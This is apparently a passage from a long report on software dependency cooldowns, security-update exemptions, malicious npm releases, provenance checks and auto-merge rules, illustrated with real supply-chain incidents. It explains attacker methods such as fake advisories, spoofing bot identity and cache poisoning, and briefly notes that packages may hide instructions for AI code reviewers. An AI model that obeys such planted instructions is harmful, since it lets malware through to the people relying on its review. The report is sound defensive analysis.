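| Daily chance of an attack through the flaw | None | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage from that attack | None | $100,000 | $50,000 |

With the shares from Dreizler's list, they give these expected losses:

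| Wait | Poisoned releases still uncaught | Routine update | Fastify fix | Build-tool fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 day | 50% | $25 | $2,025 | $30 |
| 3 days | 30% | $15 | $5,900 | $30 |
| 7 days | 20% | $10 | $13,200 | $45 |
| 14 days | 20% | $10 | $24,600 | $80 |

Waiting never adds to the loss for the routine update, so it has no break-even delay. But the benefit shrinks quickly. The first day saves $25, while each day between the third and the seventh saves little more than a dollar. If the team values getting a routine update a day sooner at $2, it should stop waiting after about three days.

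For the Fastify fix, the break-even delay is zero. Waiting saves at most $50, and each day of delay costs about $2,000. Even a half-hour delay costs about $42 and saves about $5, because only one of the ten attacks ended that quickly.

Waiting eight days to install the build-tool fix adds as much risk as it avoids. The total risk is lowest with a wait of one to three days. But a poisoned build tool does its harm on the runner, as soon as the pipeline tests the proposed update. Delaying only the merge would therefore not reduce the risk from a poisoned release, unless the tests run in a job with nothing to steal.

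### Which inputs change the answer

The Fastify result hardly depends on the guesses. If poisoned releases were ten times as common, a one-day wait would save $250 but still cost $2,000. The wait would pay for itself only if one security fix in 25 were poisoned, or if a poisoned release did 80 times as much damage as an attack through the flaw.

The build-tool result depends heavily on two estimates. If only one release in 20,000 is poisoned, the break-even delay drops from eight days to half a day. If the chance of an attack is ten times smaller instead, the delay rises to about three months. Nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten, so no team can reliably calculate the right delay for such a fix.

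Most security fixes fall between these two cases. If an attack through either version would cost $100,000, waiting three days avoids an average of $35 in losses from a bad new release. The wait is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an attack through the old version exceeds about one in 8,600 a day, or roughly 4% a year. A web server with a published flaw can easily exceed that rate. The risk from a flaw that the program can't reach is probably well below it, so the fix can wait with the routine updates.

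A reader of Brockmeier's article, posting as farnz, argued that many sites can accept a week's delay even for flaws that attackers scan for. If attackers can probe only 1% of sites a day, a given site will probably get through the week unharmed. That is true, but farnz compares the risk of waiting with a certain attack instead of with the risk of installing the new release. For notes-api, a 1% daily chance of attack means an expected loss of about $1,000 a day, compared with a single expected loss of $50 from the new release.

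*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* draws a more sweeping conclusion from a model that assumes 25 newly disclosed flaws a year in a project's dependencies. An eight-day cooldown leaves each flaw open seven days longer than a daily check would, which adds 175 days of exposure a year. The cooldown prevents about one compromise every 69 years. It is therefore worthwhile only if one compromise is at least as bad as about 12,000 days of exposure to a known flaw. The post calls its inputs "priors, not measurements" and says the true figure could be 6,000 or 30,000 days.

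The model uses a single ratio to compare the damage from a poisoned release with the damage from a day of exposure to a flaw, but that ratio varies widely between flaws. In the examples above, a poisoned release does as much damage as 50 days of exposure to the Fastify flaw, or 20,000 days of exposure to the build-tool flaw. The model also applies the cooldown to security fixes, which accounts for all 175 days. The post says that a cooldown that let fixes for listed flaws through would avoid this cost, and criticizes mainstream Python tools for not offering one. Its argument therefore counts against a cooldown that covers every update, but supports one that exempts security fixes, as Dependabot's does.

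### Why security updates skip the wait

Dependabot's three-day wait applies to version updates but not security updates. According to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*, Renovate also exempts security updates and raises them as soon as it detects them.

The exemption is crude because the bots can't distinguish the Fastify fix from the build-tool fix. Merging the build-tool fix immediately, when it could have waited three days, costs notes-api $20, while holding the Fastify fix for three days costs more than $5,800. If at least one security fix in 290 resembles the Fastify one, exempting all of them costs less than delaying all of them.

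A project gets this benefit only if it has turned on security updates. GitHub warns anyone who plans to slow down version updates that security updates also require the dependency graph and dependency alerts. Without security updates, every fix waits for the routine schedule.

### Who reviews an advisory

The exemption begins when GitHub has reviewed the advisory. According to GitHub's *Global security advisories*, curators in the company's Security Lab check that the report is valid and that its description is complete. They can do this without reading the fixed release's code, so a reviewed advisory is good evidence that the flaw exists but weak evidence that the fix is safe to install.

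Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, studied 288,604 advisories published up to August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 8.2% of them. Many of the others concern software outside the package ecosystems GitHub covers.

The researchers also measured how old the fixed release was when GitHub finished its review. These figures cover advisories published after June 2022:

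| Source of the advisory | A quarter reviewed within | Half within | Nine-tenths within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers, on GitHub | 0.5 days | 2 days | 79 days |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 7 days | 28 days | 673 days |

Most of the delay for advisories from the national database came before GitHub received them. Once they arrived, the median review took less than a day.

A project that relies only on security updates therefore gets the fix for a typical flaw in the national database four weeks after the fix is released. A version update with a three-day cooldown would have delivered it weeks earlier, although nobody would have known then that it fixed a security flaw.

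*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects rarely gain this head start. When a fix came out before the flaw was disclosed, projects that used the package usually failed to adopt it in time, and most of the delay came before anyone had proposed the update. Dependabot's version updates were associated with the shortest delays, but few projects used them. A project that turns off routine updates to avoid the noise therefore also loses some early security fixes.

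The same delays make the exemption safer than it looks. By the time Dependabot opens the security update for a typical flaw from the national database, the fixed release is already 28 days old, which is longer than any common cooldown. The exemption is risky mainly for advisories that maintainers write themselves, because half of those reach projects when the fix is less than about two days old.

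### The lowest fixed version or the newest

According to GitHub, Dependabot proposes the lowest version that contains the fix. The usual reason is compatibility, since a smaller upgrade is less likely to break the program, but choosing the lowest version also helps protect against poisoned releases.

Suppose the advisory names Fastify 5.6.1 as the first fixed version, and a week later an attacker steals a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious 5.6.2. Notes-api, still on 5.6.0, gets a security update to 5.6.1. A bot that chose the newest version would have picked 5.6.2, and the cooldown would not have stopped it because the update responds to a genuine advisory. The lowest fixed version is normally the oldest, so people have had the most time to find problems in it.

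The lowest fixed version may contain a different flaw that a later release fixes, in which case the project needs a second update. Choosing the lowest fixed version also gives no protection if the attacker published it, which is possible if the attacker already controlled the package's publishing account when the flaw became known.

### Malware presented as an urgent fix

An attacker with a stolen account could publish a malicious release and call it a critical security fix in the release notes. Dependabot does not act on that claim. Without a reviewed advisory, it treats the release as a version update and holds it for three days. The claim is more likely to mislead a person, who may install the release by hand.

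To use the exemption, the attacker has to get an advisory through review. Whoever controls a package's repository can write one that describes a plausible but invented flaw and names the malicious release as the first fixed version. If GitHub's curators accepted it, Dependabot would at once propose the release to every project that uses the package and has security updates on. Projects that merge security updates automatically would install it without anyone reviewing it.

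Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how likely this is. One, mathstuf, suggested letting releases with a vulnerability report skip a waiting period, since getting such a report takes more than a stolen key. Another, ju3Ceemi, answered that "Everybody can issue CVEs" (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws). mathstuf replied that a report would draw a lot of attention to a release that the attacker wants nobody to examine.

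The timing mostly supports mathstuf's argument. Segal and colleagues found that the median review of a maintainer's advisory took about 11 hours, and half of the attacks Dreizler listed were over within four hours. A fake advisory would often still be awaiting review when scanners found the malware. But GitHub reviewed a quarter of maintainers' advisories within about four hours, so a fake one might sometimes pass review before the malware was found.

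These advisories also get less outside scrutiny than their official form suggests. On maintainers' advisories, at least half of the credited reviews came from people with no earlier credited reviews, compared with a median of 33 earlier reviews elsewhere. Segal and colleagues think this is because the people doing the work are the project's own maintainers, whose accounts are the ones an attacker would have stolen.

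A subtler attack would alter a real advisory. Anyone can suggest changes to an advisory, and GitHub's curators review them. An attacker could claim that the fix in 5.6.1 was incomplete and that 5.6.2, which is malicious, completes it. Incomplete fixes are common enough to make this claim plausible. If the curators accepted it, the advisory would list 5.6.2 as the lowest fixed version.

A project can reduce this risk without delaying every fix. It could merge a security update automatically if the fixed release has already passed the normal cooldown, or if the advisory came from someone other than the package's maintainers. It would immediately send a day-old fix to a person for review if only the maintainers had vouched for it. If attackers were exploiting the Fastify flaw, waiting overnight for that review would still leave notes-api exposed, so the project would need someone on call.

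### When the package manager blocks the fix

Bots and package managers apply their cooldowns separately, and the two can conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a project whose tests began to fail after it moved to pnpm 11, which by default rejects releases less than 24 hours old. While writing the lockfile for an ordinary update, Dependabot also picked up the latest version of caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency with a new release almost every day. That version was about four hours old when pnpm checked the lockfile in the pipeline, so pnpm stopped the installation.

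Dependabot's cooldown couldn't prevent this because it applies only to the package the bot set out to update. Renovate's documentation warns of the same gap and recommends setting a minimum age in both the bot and the package manager.

The same check can delay security fixes. Dependabot has npm ignore any minimum age while it prepares a security update, according to the release notes for version 0.379.0, but this applies only to the bot's own run. If the project uses pnpm, its test workflow then installs the proposed lockfile under the project's settings, and since version 11.1.3 pnpm has aborted the installation if any entry is too new. The tests fail, and an auto-merge rule that depends on them won't merge the fix until it is a day old. For the Fastify fix, that delay would cost notes-api about $2,000.

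*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes a similar deadlock in Python. The project's scanner fails the build because a package has a known flaw, but uv won't install the fix because that release is too new. Requiring the fixed version explicitly doesn't help, because uv filters out new releases before it checks requirements and then reports that no such version exists. The build stays broken until the cooldown ends or somebody writes an exception.

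### How to write an exception

*How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes how a one-day minimum release age blocked an urgent fix for a major library that Shigeoka's team needed in December 2025. The `minimumReleaseAgeExclude` setting lists packages that may skip the wait.

The scope of each cooldown exemption matters most. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the entry `fastify` exempts every version of Fastify, including any future malicious one, while `fastify@5.6.1` exempts only that version. The `pnpm audit --fix` command finds the lowest version that fixes each known flaw and, if the cooldown would block it, adds only that version to the exemption list.

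Exceptions tend to stay on the list. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* predicts that within a year the list will cover every security-critical package in the project, so the cooldown will protect only the packages that matter least. This is a good objection to exempting whole packages, but a weaker one to exempting single versions. A single-version exemption has no use once the project moves to another version, and pnpm has an optional setting that deletes it at that point. A developer who needs a fix only once can avoid the list by adding `--min-release-age=0` to a single npm install command, as AWS recommends.

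However, that flag lifts the age limit for every package the command installs. Both the poisoned axios 1.14.1 and plain-crypto-js, the new package that carried the malicious code, would have been installed. An exception for axios 1.14.1 alone would have kept the limit in place for plain-crypto-js, and a strict package manager would have refused to install it.

pnpm is strict in this way only if the project has set the minimum age itself. Under the built-in default, if every version that fits a requirement is too new, pnpm installs one of them anyway and adds it to the list of exceptions. A team that writes the default value of 1,440 minutes into its own settings gets the same 24 hours, but pnpm then refuses such packages. It costs one line.

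### Data that would settle the inputs

The chance that a release is poisoned is the easiest input to estimate more accurately, because the registries already hold the records. They would need to publish the total number of releases of established packages and how many of those turned out to be malicious. GitHub's yearly count of npm malware advisories can't supply this, since it doesn't separate hijacked packages from ones that were malicious from the start. Publishing the same two numbers separately for releases that fix a reviewed advisory would show whether attackers use the security exemption.

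The registries could also publish when each malicious release appeared and when they removed it. The evidence would then come from hundreds of ordinary attacks instead of ten famous ones, and scanners may catch ordinary attacks faster or slower.

The daily chance of an attack is harder to measure. Decoy servers count attempts against popular server software, but the decision for notes-api depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds against an application that uses a particular library. To measure this, researchers would have to follow a large sample of exposed applications after each disclosure, including the many disclosures that lead to no attacks. As a partial step, the Java study includes a plan to divide each project's exposure into the time before a fix exists, the time before the project has any update automation and the time before the project adopts the fix. Only the last depends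 on the project's cooldown.

Nobody has yet measured directly whether cooldowns work. Researchers could start with the 135 projects with a cooldown that Tanaka and colleagues identified. Most of these projects' lockfiles are public, as are the lists of malicious releases, so researchers could check how often the lockfiles included a malicious release and compare the results with those for similar projects that don't wait.

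## Can tests, reviewers and provenance expose a bad update?

An auto-merge rule needs some evidence that a release is sound, whether the project merges it on the first day or after a week. The evidence is usually passing tests, sometimes with a malware scan or a signed build record. A bad update may break the program or contain malicious code, and a check that catches one problem may miss the other.

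In September 2026 an attacker produced both failures in one afternoon with two releases of dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI agents to outside tools. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that the first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and broke the package's installation. The next, 0.2.21, contained a working loader, a short program that fetches more malicious code. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, calls the loader GHAPPIER. Any project that tested 0.2.20 would have rejected it because it wouldn't install, but 0.2.21 could have passed the same tests.

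### How much of a dependency the tests run

The standard figures on tests are old. *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) examined 521 well-tested Java projects, whose tests covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to transitive ones. Hejderup and Gousios also created more than 1.1 million artificial updates containing simple faults. In a talk about 262 projects, *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup said that the average test suite detected 47% of the faulty updates to direct dependencies and 35% of those to transitive ones.

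Passing tests are therefore modest evidence that an update is sound. Suppose one update in 20 breaks something in notes-api, and its tests catch 47% of those breaks and never fail on a sound update. An update that passes still has about a one-in-37 chance of breaking something. Real tests also fail on sound updates. An earlier study that He and colleagues cite found that many of the Greenkeeper bot's warnings about breaking updates were false alarms, caused by problems in the projects' own pipelines.

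The Java compiler rejects some broken updates before any test runs. BUMP, a collection of 571 real Java updates that broke a project, classes only 188 as test failures. The rest failed in other ways, such as not compiling. JavaScript has no equivalent check by default, so if a new release of a dependency removes a function, notes-api may run normally until a user does something that calls it.

AI-written tests could fill some of the gaps. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a tool that finds every method in a project that calls a given library and asks a language model to write tests for each one. The tool then runs the tests against the old and new versions of the library. A test that passes on the old version but fails on the new one indicates a breaking change.

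The best setup caught 27 of 89 real breaks, at about $0.90 per break caught. Most of the 27 were crashes. The tests seldom detected changes in behavior when the library kept running, which are also harder for developers to spot.

Those results come from GPT-4o and two other models that are well behind current ones, so newer models may do better. But the experiment used only breaks that the projects' own tests had already caught, so it doesn't measure how many unnoticed breaks the tool would find. Raj and colleagues also left out 60 updates because they couldn't find a direct call to the library in the project's code. Often the project used the library only through another dependency, and existing tests are also weakest on these transitive dependencies.

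Developers seem to act on tests. Mohayeji, Constantinou and colleagues found that projects with tests and CI tools were more likely to merge Dependabot's security updates. Developers who declined an update often fixed the flaw by hand, sometimes months later, so a false alarm from the tests can leave a real flaw open for months.

### Why malware passes the tests

A test checks whether a program does what its developers expect. If an attacker adds credential-stealing code to a date-formatting package but leaves the formatting alone, the tests still pass.

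Running the tests may itself start the malware. Microsoft (2026) describes a 14 July attack on the AsyncAPI project's npm packages, in which five malicious versions appeared within about ninety minutes. Their loader ran when a program imported the package, so npm 12's block on install scripts would not have stopped it. Any test that imported the package would have started the loader on the CI runner.

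Other malware stays inactive during tests. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a post updated in August 2026, describes a malicious file that someone added to the package typo-crypto in March 2025. The file downloads its payload only when it receives an input beginning with 0098273. No ordinary test would supply such an input. The malicious versions of chalk and debug were harmless in most test runs because their code attacked cryptocurrency wallets in web browsers.

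### What a reviewer can see

When Dependabot proposes an update to Fastify 5.6.1, the lockfile change replaces a version number, a download address and a hash. The hash of a malicious file looks as random as the hash of a good one. A reviewer who approves this change has confirmed little more than the package's name and version number.

A lockfile can reveal a new transitive dependency. The poisoned axios release would have added an entry for plain-crypto-js, and a careful reviewer might have asked why a library for web requests needed it. This clue is less useful in a large update that adds a dozen legitimate packages, and it is absent if the attacker puts the malicious code in the updated package itself.

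A reviewer can also read the release notes and the source code on GitHub, but npm doesn't build packages from that source. The publisher uploads a finished archive, which may legitimately differ from the repository because many projects compile or compress their code before publishing. An attacker can add malicious code at that stage and leave the repository clean.

Comparing the two published archives with `npm diff` is safer, but malicious code can still be easy to miss. GHAPPIER's loader was one line in a 99-kilobyte file.

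Reviewers can't detect some attacks even if they read every line. AWS reports packages whose payload is encrypted with a key that isn't in the package, so the reader finds only a decryption routine and a block of unreadable data. Other packages fetch a script or settings from a server when they start. The attacker can keep that server harmless while people review the package and change its contents later. Every installed copy then becomes malicious without a new release to review.

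AI agents also install packages faster than people can read them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) cites Bloom Security's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' dependencies.

### Malware scanners and AI reviewers

Scanners check a package for suspicious code, such as an install script that contacts an unfamiliar server, or they run the package in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. AI reviewers analyze the code to assess its purpose. The value of either depends on how many malicious releases it catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags.

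A hypothetical scanner catches 95% of malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one update in 2,000 is malicious, the scanner will raise about 21 alarms per 2,000 updates, and only one will be real. notes-api, with 200 updates a year, would get about two false alarms, which a person could easily check. A registry that received 20,000 releases a day would get about 200 false alarms a day and couldn't safely remove packages based on these alarms alone. A scanner that raises too many false alarms for a registry may therefore still work well as a condition for auto-merge.

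A clean result from the same scanner would lower the chance that an update is poisoned from one in 2,000 to about one in 40,000. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers can test their code on public scanners before releasing it, and a catch rate measured on old malware doesn't account for that.

AWS describes several ways attackers now avoid detection. Some split the malicious code across packages, so that one holds encrypted data, a second decrypts it and a third runs the result. A scanner that checks each package separately finds nothing wrong with any of them. Other malware checks for signs of a real developer's computer, such as a plausible username and a history of local files, and does nothing if they are missing. A clean result from an isolated environment may therefore mean only that the malware detected the environment and stayed inactive.

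Generative AI has made malicious packages look more legitimate. Broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware used to make them easier to spot. According to AWS, attackers can now surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of well-commented generated code, convincing documentation and a plausible project history. They can also rewrite each copy so that no two match. AWS expects more packages to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers, a form of prompt injection. The AWS post gives no counts or detection rates, and Amazon sells a scanner, so the post is better evidence that these methods exist than that they are common.

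Scanners can also miss malicious packages because advisories are late or missing. The malicious typo-crypto file dates from March 2025, but its entry in OSV, a public database of flaws and malware, has a 2026 number. Mascellino reports that in the GHAPPIER case, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory when CloudSEK published its findings, eleven days after the attack. A project with 0.2.21 in its lockfile would have received no alert. Both packages were far less widely used than axios, and researchers watch popular packages much more closely.

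### What a signed build record proves

Provenance is a signed record of which repository and workflow built a release. With trusted publishing, Fastify's release workflow gets an identity token from GitHub and sends it to Sigstore, a public signing service. The workflow then signs a statement that links the repository, workflow and commit to the hash of the package file. The statement goes into a public log.

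Anyone who downloads the package can then check that its hash matches the statement and that the signature is genuine. GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* lists these checks and a third, which confirms that the registry accepted the release from an authorised user or token.

If the checks succeed, the file came from the workflow named in its provenance statement, running on the commit named there. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code, but it gives developers a link to the source and build instructions, which they can judge for themselves.

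Provenance is most useful against someone who steals a maintainer's npm credentials and publishes from another computer. The attacker can't produce a valid record from Fastify's repository, so the release has either no provenance or a record that points to another repository. A project would notice only if it checked, because npm also installs packages without provenance. getcommit.dev's *npm Trusted Publishing is a column now*, a tool maker's blog post, points out that the registry's website displays a provenance badge, but a developer installing a package looks at a lockfile instead. An auto-merge rule therefore needs a separate provenance check.

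### Malicious releases with valid provenance

In several attacks in 2026, the malicious release had a genuine record because the attacker had published it through the project's own pipeline.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, analysed the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May the attacker opened a pull request from a fork, ran code through a `pull_request_target` workflow and poisoned the cache that the release workflow used. When the release workflow restored the cache, the attacker's code read the workflow's identity token from the runner's memory and published 84 malicious package files. The files' provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch.

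SLSA grades build systems by level. Level 2 requires a hosted system that produces an authenticated record of the build, which npm's provenance provides. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't tamper with another's cache and the build's own code can't reach the signing key. According to some reports, the TanStack packages had Level 3 records. The SLSA project says the build system didn't meet Level 3, and that a system that did would have prevented this attack.

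TanStack's tests detected a problem, and both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. By then, the attacker had already used the stolen token to release the packages. An alert for any release published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm in them. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm's trusted publishing checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it came from. The attackers could therefore publish from a temporary branch without touching the protected main branch. The provenance recorded the temporary branch, so anyone who compared it with the branch used for earlier releases would have had a warning.

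Such a comparison would not have exposed GHAPPIER, because the attacker could push code to dforge-mcp's main branch. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine gave the attacker this access. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to main would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow to publish without human involvement. Version 0.2.21 was the latest release for almost 36 minutes. The loader ran when someone started the package's server and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

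The provenance record for 0.2.21 correctly identifies the attacker's commit, which leads investigators straight to the malicious change. But as CloudSEK put it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes what starts a release workflow, although in this case the maintainers would have had only 14 minutes to react.

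npm's staged publishing would have given them more time, because each release waits for a maintainer's approval. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that let a workflow submit a release for that approval but not publish it. These tokens can still move a package's version labels, however. A thief could probably point the label `latest` at an old release with a known flaw, and people installing the package for the first time would get that release.

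### Abandoned repository names

Trusted publishing had its own flaw, which Bloom Security reported to GitHub in June 2026. When a maintainer authorised a repository to publish a package, npm stored the repository's name, such as `fastify/fastify`. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the workflow's token. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm did not check that number until the repository had published its first release.

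If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Zorz notes that this averages only several hundred downloads per package, and that GitHub already prevents the reuse of some popular repositories' names.

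A release hijacked in this way would have had valid provenance from the attacker's repository, under the name the maintainer had chosen. It might also have been the package's first release with any provenance. A tool that treats provenance as a good sign would then have rated the malicious release above the genuine ones.

Since October, authorisations have expired after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a release in that time. The first release ties the authorisation to the repository's permanent number. npm also rejects publishing tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, as it already did for those triggered by `pull_request_target`. Bloom says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

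### Which checks catch which failures

Independent rebuilding can expose tampering that provenance misses. Someone else builds the package from the same source on a separate system and compares the result with the published file. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have matched the malicious ones, but rebuilding dforge-mcp from the attacker's commit would have reproduced the malware. The method also requires builds to produce identical output every time, which many projects' builds don't do.

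| Check | Updates that break the program | Malicious updates |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests | About half of simple faults in direct dependencies and a third in transitive ones, in older Java research | Rarely any |
| AI-written tests | Some crashes, few changes in behaviour | Rarely any |
| Reading the lockfile change | None | Only those that add a suspicious package |
| Comparing the published files | Some, if the reviewer knows the code | Those with readable malicious code, but not encrypted or later-downloaded payloads |
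| Malware scan or AI review | Few | Many familiar methods, but fewer split, disguised or inactive payloads |
| Requiring valid provenance | None | Releases published outside the project's pipeline |
| Comparing provenance with earlier releases | None | Releases from an unusual branch, as at Red Hat, but not TanStack or GHAPPIER |
| Independent rebuild | None | Tampering during the build, as at TanStack, but not malicious source code, as in GHAPPIER |

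## Rules for automatic merging, tried on real incidents

Every check misses some kind of bad update, so a project that merges automatically has to combine several checks with a delay before merging. Many projects do neither, which left them exposed to the axios attack of March 2026. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* counts at least 895 public repositories that moved to a malicious axios version. Dependabot made the first of these changes five minutes after the release appeared. In the 527 repositories that GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 pull requests with the malicious version. Projects merged 95 of them, and bots performed 50 of those merges.

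One of those projects was generator-jhipster, an open-source tool that generates web applications. Dependabot proposed the update 40 minutes after the release, and the project's workflow merged it 16 minutes later. The workflow checked that Dependabot had opened the proposal and that the update wasn't a major one. Both were true, so nothing malfunctioned. Dependabot's default cooldown, introduced that July, would have held the proposal back.

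### Three ways to merge without a person

GitHub's built-in auto-merge, which someone enables for an individual pull request, merges it once the project's required reviews and status checks are complete. If the project requires none, nothing blocks the merge.

A workflow can switch on automatic merging, as generator-jhipster's does, and GitGuardian's search of GitHub returned thousands of similar workflows. The conditions for merging take up a few lines of the workflow file, and anything those lines leave out goes unchecked. GitHub also publishes a sample workflow that approves every Dependabot pull request. If a project requires one approving review and copies this sample, Dependabot's changes will meet that requirement without anyone reading them.

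An outside program can also merge changes. Renovate can merge its own proposals when the checks pass, and GOV.UK runs a central service that merges for many repositories. A central service lets one team correct a faulty rule everywhere at once, but it needs a credential that can change every project it serves.

### A bot's name on a stranger's change

Many merge workflows first check that Dependabot triggered them, often by reading `github.actor`. Sonar explains that this field names whoever triggered the event, for instance by updating the pull request's branch, and that person may not have written the change.

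An outsider can exploit the difference without access to the project. Dependabot also works on forks, where it builds its branches on top of whatever the fork's owner has added. The outsider can open a pull request from such a branch to the original project and then get Dependabot to refresh it. Dependabot has then triggered the latest event, although the pull request contains the outsider's code. A workflow that runs on `pull_request_target` and checks only `github.actor` will merge it.

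Hugo Vincent first described the problem in Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation*. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* reports that attackers used it against Kong's Ingress Controller in December 2024. In April 2026, Lupin & Holmes' *First Week, First Hack* described the same mistake in a package with 40 million weekly downloads. Some projects may have copied the mistake from an older GitHub sample workflow, which also read `github.actor`. GitHub's current samples check who opened the proposal.

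Other signs of identity are even weaker. PyPI once had a workflow that accepted any branch whose name began with "dependabot", though anyone can choose a branch name. According to Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI*, the administrators switched to checking the proposal's author. They then went through 2,874 proposals from such branches and found that the real bot had created them all.

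The name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because the committer can type in any name. Checkmarx's *Surprise* describes how attackers used stolen tokens in July 2023 to add malicious commits, disguised as Dependabot's, to hundreds of repositories.

Checking the proposal's author, in the field `github.event.pull_request.user.login`, prevents outsiders' proposals from being merged automatically. But someone with write access or a stolen token can still add a commit to a branch that Dependabot opened, because Dependabot remains the proposal's author. A stricter workflow therefore also confirms that every commit has Dependabot's verified signature. A popular merging action lacked this check before version 3.2.0, a flaw recorded in Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-19473 · Github · Github-Action-Merge-Dependabot* (2022).

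Some projects also let Dependabot bypass the rules that protect the main branch. Until GitHub removed Dependabot's merge command in January 2026, an intruder with write access to such a project could alter the bot's branch and tell the bot to merge it. BoostSecurity advises projects that keep the bypass to protect Dependabot's branches as strictly as the main one. Two scanners can find workflows with weak identity checks. One, zizmor, flags bot conditions that an attacker could spoof. The other, poutine, has a rule for merge workflows, described in BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge*.

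### Optional checks, broad tokens and full queues

Even a careful project can have tests that don't block a merge because nobody marked them as required. GOV.UK's developers listed their required jobs by name in a central file, and recognised that the list could become outdated whenever a team renamed or added a job.

The merging credential is often stronger than the task needs. GitHub's ordinary workflow token can't add a proposal to a merge queue, which lines up changes for merging in turn, so projects with a queue have to store a longer-lived token. GOV.UK's service uses a token that can write to every repository the organisation owns. *govuk-dependabot-merger* (2023) explains that limiting the token to named repositories might have been safer, but someone would have had to sign in and edit it each time a team joined.

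Any new developer can write to most GOV.UK repositories, and could have altered the merging service to extract its token and then merge malicious code into live applications. To reduce this risk, GOV.UK lets only production administrators change the service, according to another of the service's design records, *govuk-dependabot-merger* (2023). These administrators already had access to equivalent credentials.

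GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether Dependabot's limit on open proposals can block security updates, which GOV.UK says has happened in the past. GitHub's current reference page gives a default limit of five for version updates and no limit for security updates, but in April 2026 another GitHub page still gave a separate limit of ten for security updates. In either case, the version-update limit can block a fix whose advisory is awaiting review, because the fix counts as a version update. Under the default limit, a team with five unmerged major upgrades would never see that fix.

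### The GOV.UK rules

GOV.UK at first automatically merged updates only to packages that its own developers maintain, and later let teams include outside packages. A survey in early 2023 had found that more than 90% of its engineers weren't following the instructions for reviewing Dependabot's proposed updates, and over half didn't know the instructions existed. The developers concluded that human review gave a false sense of security.

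A team that opts in must meet three conditions:

- The pipeline scans dependencies for known flaws.
- The application deploys automatically after a merge, so that a fault shows up quickly and the team can tell which update caused it.
- GitHub blocks the merge if a required check fails.

Teams should also have tests that cover at least 95% of the code, and should automatically merge only patch and minor updates. Both are recommendations, and a team may accept the risk of not following them.

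The service runs once a day, except on weekends and public holidays. According to *govuk-dependabot-merger*, the service won't merge a proposal if the workflow named "CI" has failed. By default it still merges only GOV.UK's own packages. Each team can add outside packages and set exceptions, such as allowing only patch releases of the web framework Rails.

An early version rejected any proposal that also updated a transitive dependency missing from the team's list, and it merged only one proposal in three months. Most updates also change a few transitive dependencies, so the developers dropped the restriction. They acknowledged in *govuk-dependabot-merger* (2023) that this opened a small route for attackers, but they considered the risk acceptable.

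None of the three mandatory conditions would detect a newly poisoned release, because the scan would have no advisory to find. The cooldown provides the protection, but *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* only suggests it, with three days for most packages and seven for infrastructure tools. The daily schedule happens to help a little, because the malicious axios versions were available in the middle of the night in Britain, when the service doesn't run. It also delays security fixes, so one that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday.

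### Where other policies differ

The Ministry of Justice's *Dependabot guidelines*, a draft for another part of the British government, leave merging to people but set a 48-hour target for security updates. They delay patch releases by three days, minor releases by seven and major releases by 14.

GOV.UK suggests that Dependabot check for new versions monthly, to avoid swamping reviewers, while the Ministry strongly discourages anything slower than daily for live services. Security updates arrive regardless of this schedule, so the difference matters only for fixes without a reviewed advisory. Those are common enough to favour the Ministry's advice, because version updates can deliver a fix while GitHub is still reviewing the advisory, and a project that checks monthly could lose most of that head start.

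GOV.UK's sample configuration also has an `allow` rule that limits updates to direct dependencies. The Ministry warns that a dependency outside an `allow` rule gets no security updates either. If that is right, a team that copies the sample will get no security updates for its transitive dependencies. GOV.UK has accidentally disabled some security updates before, through a custom configuration.

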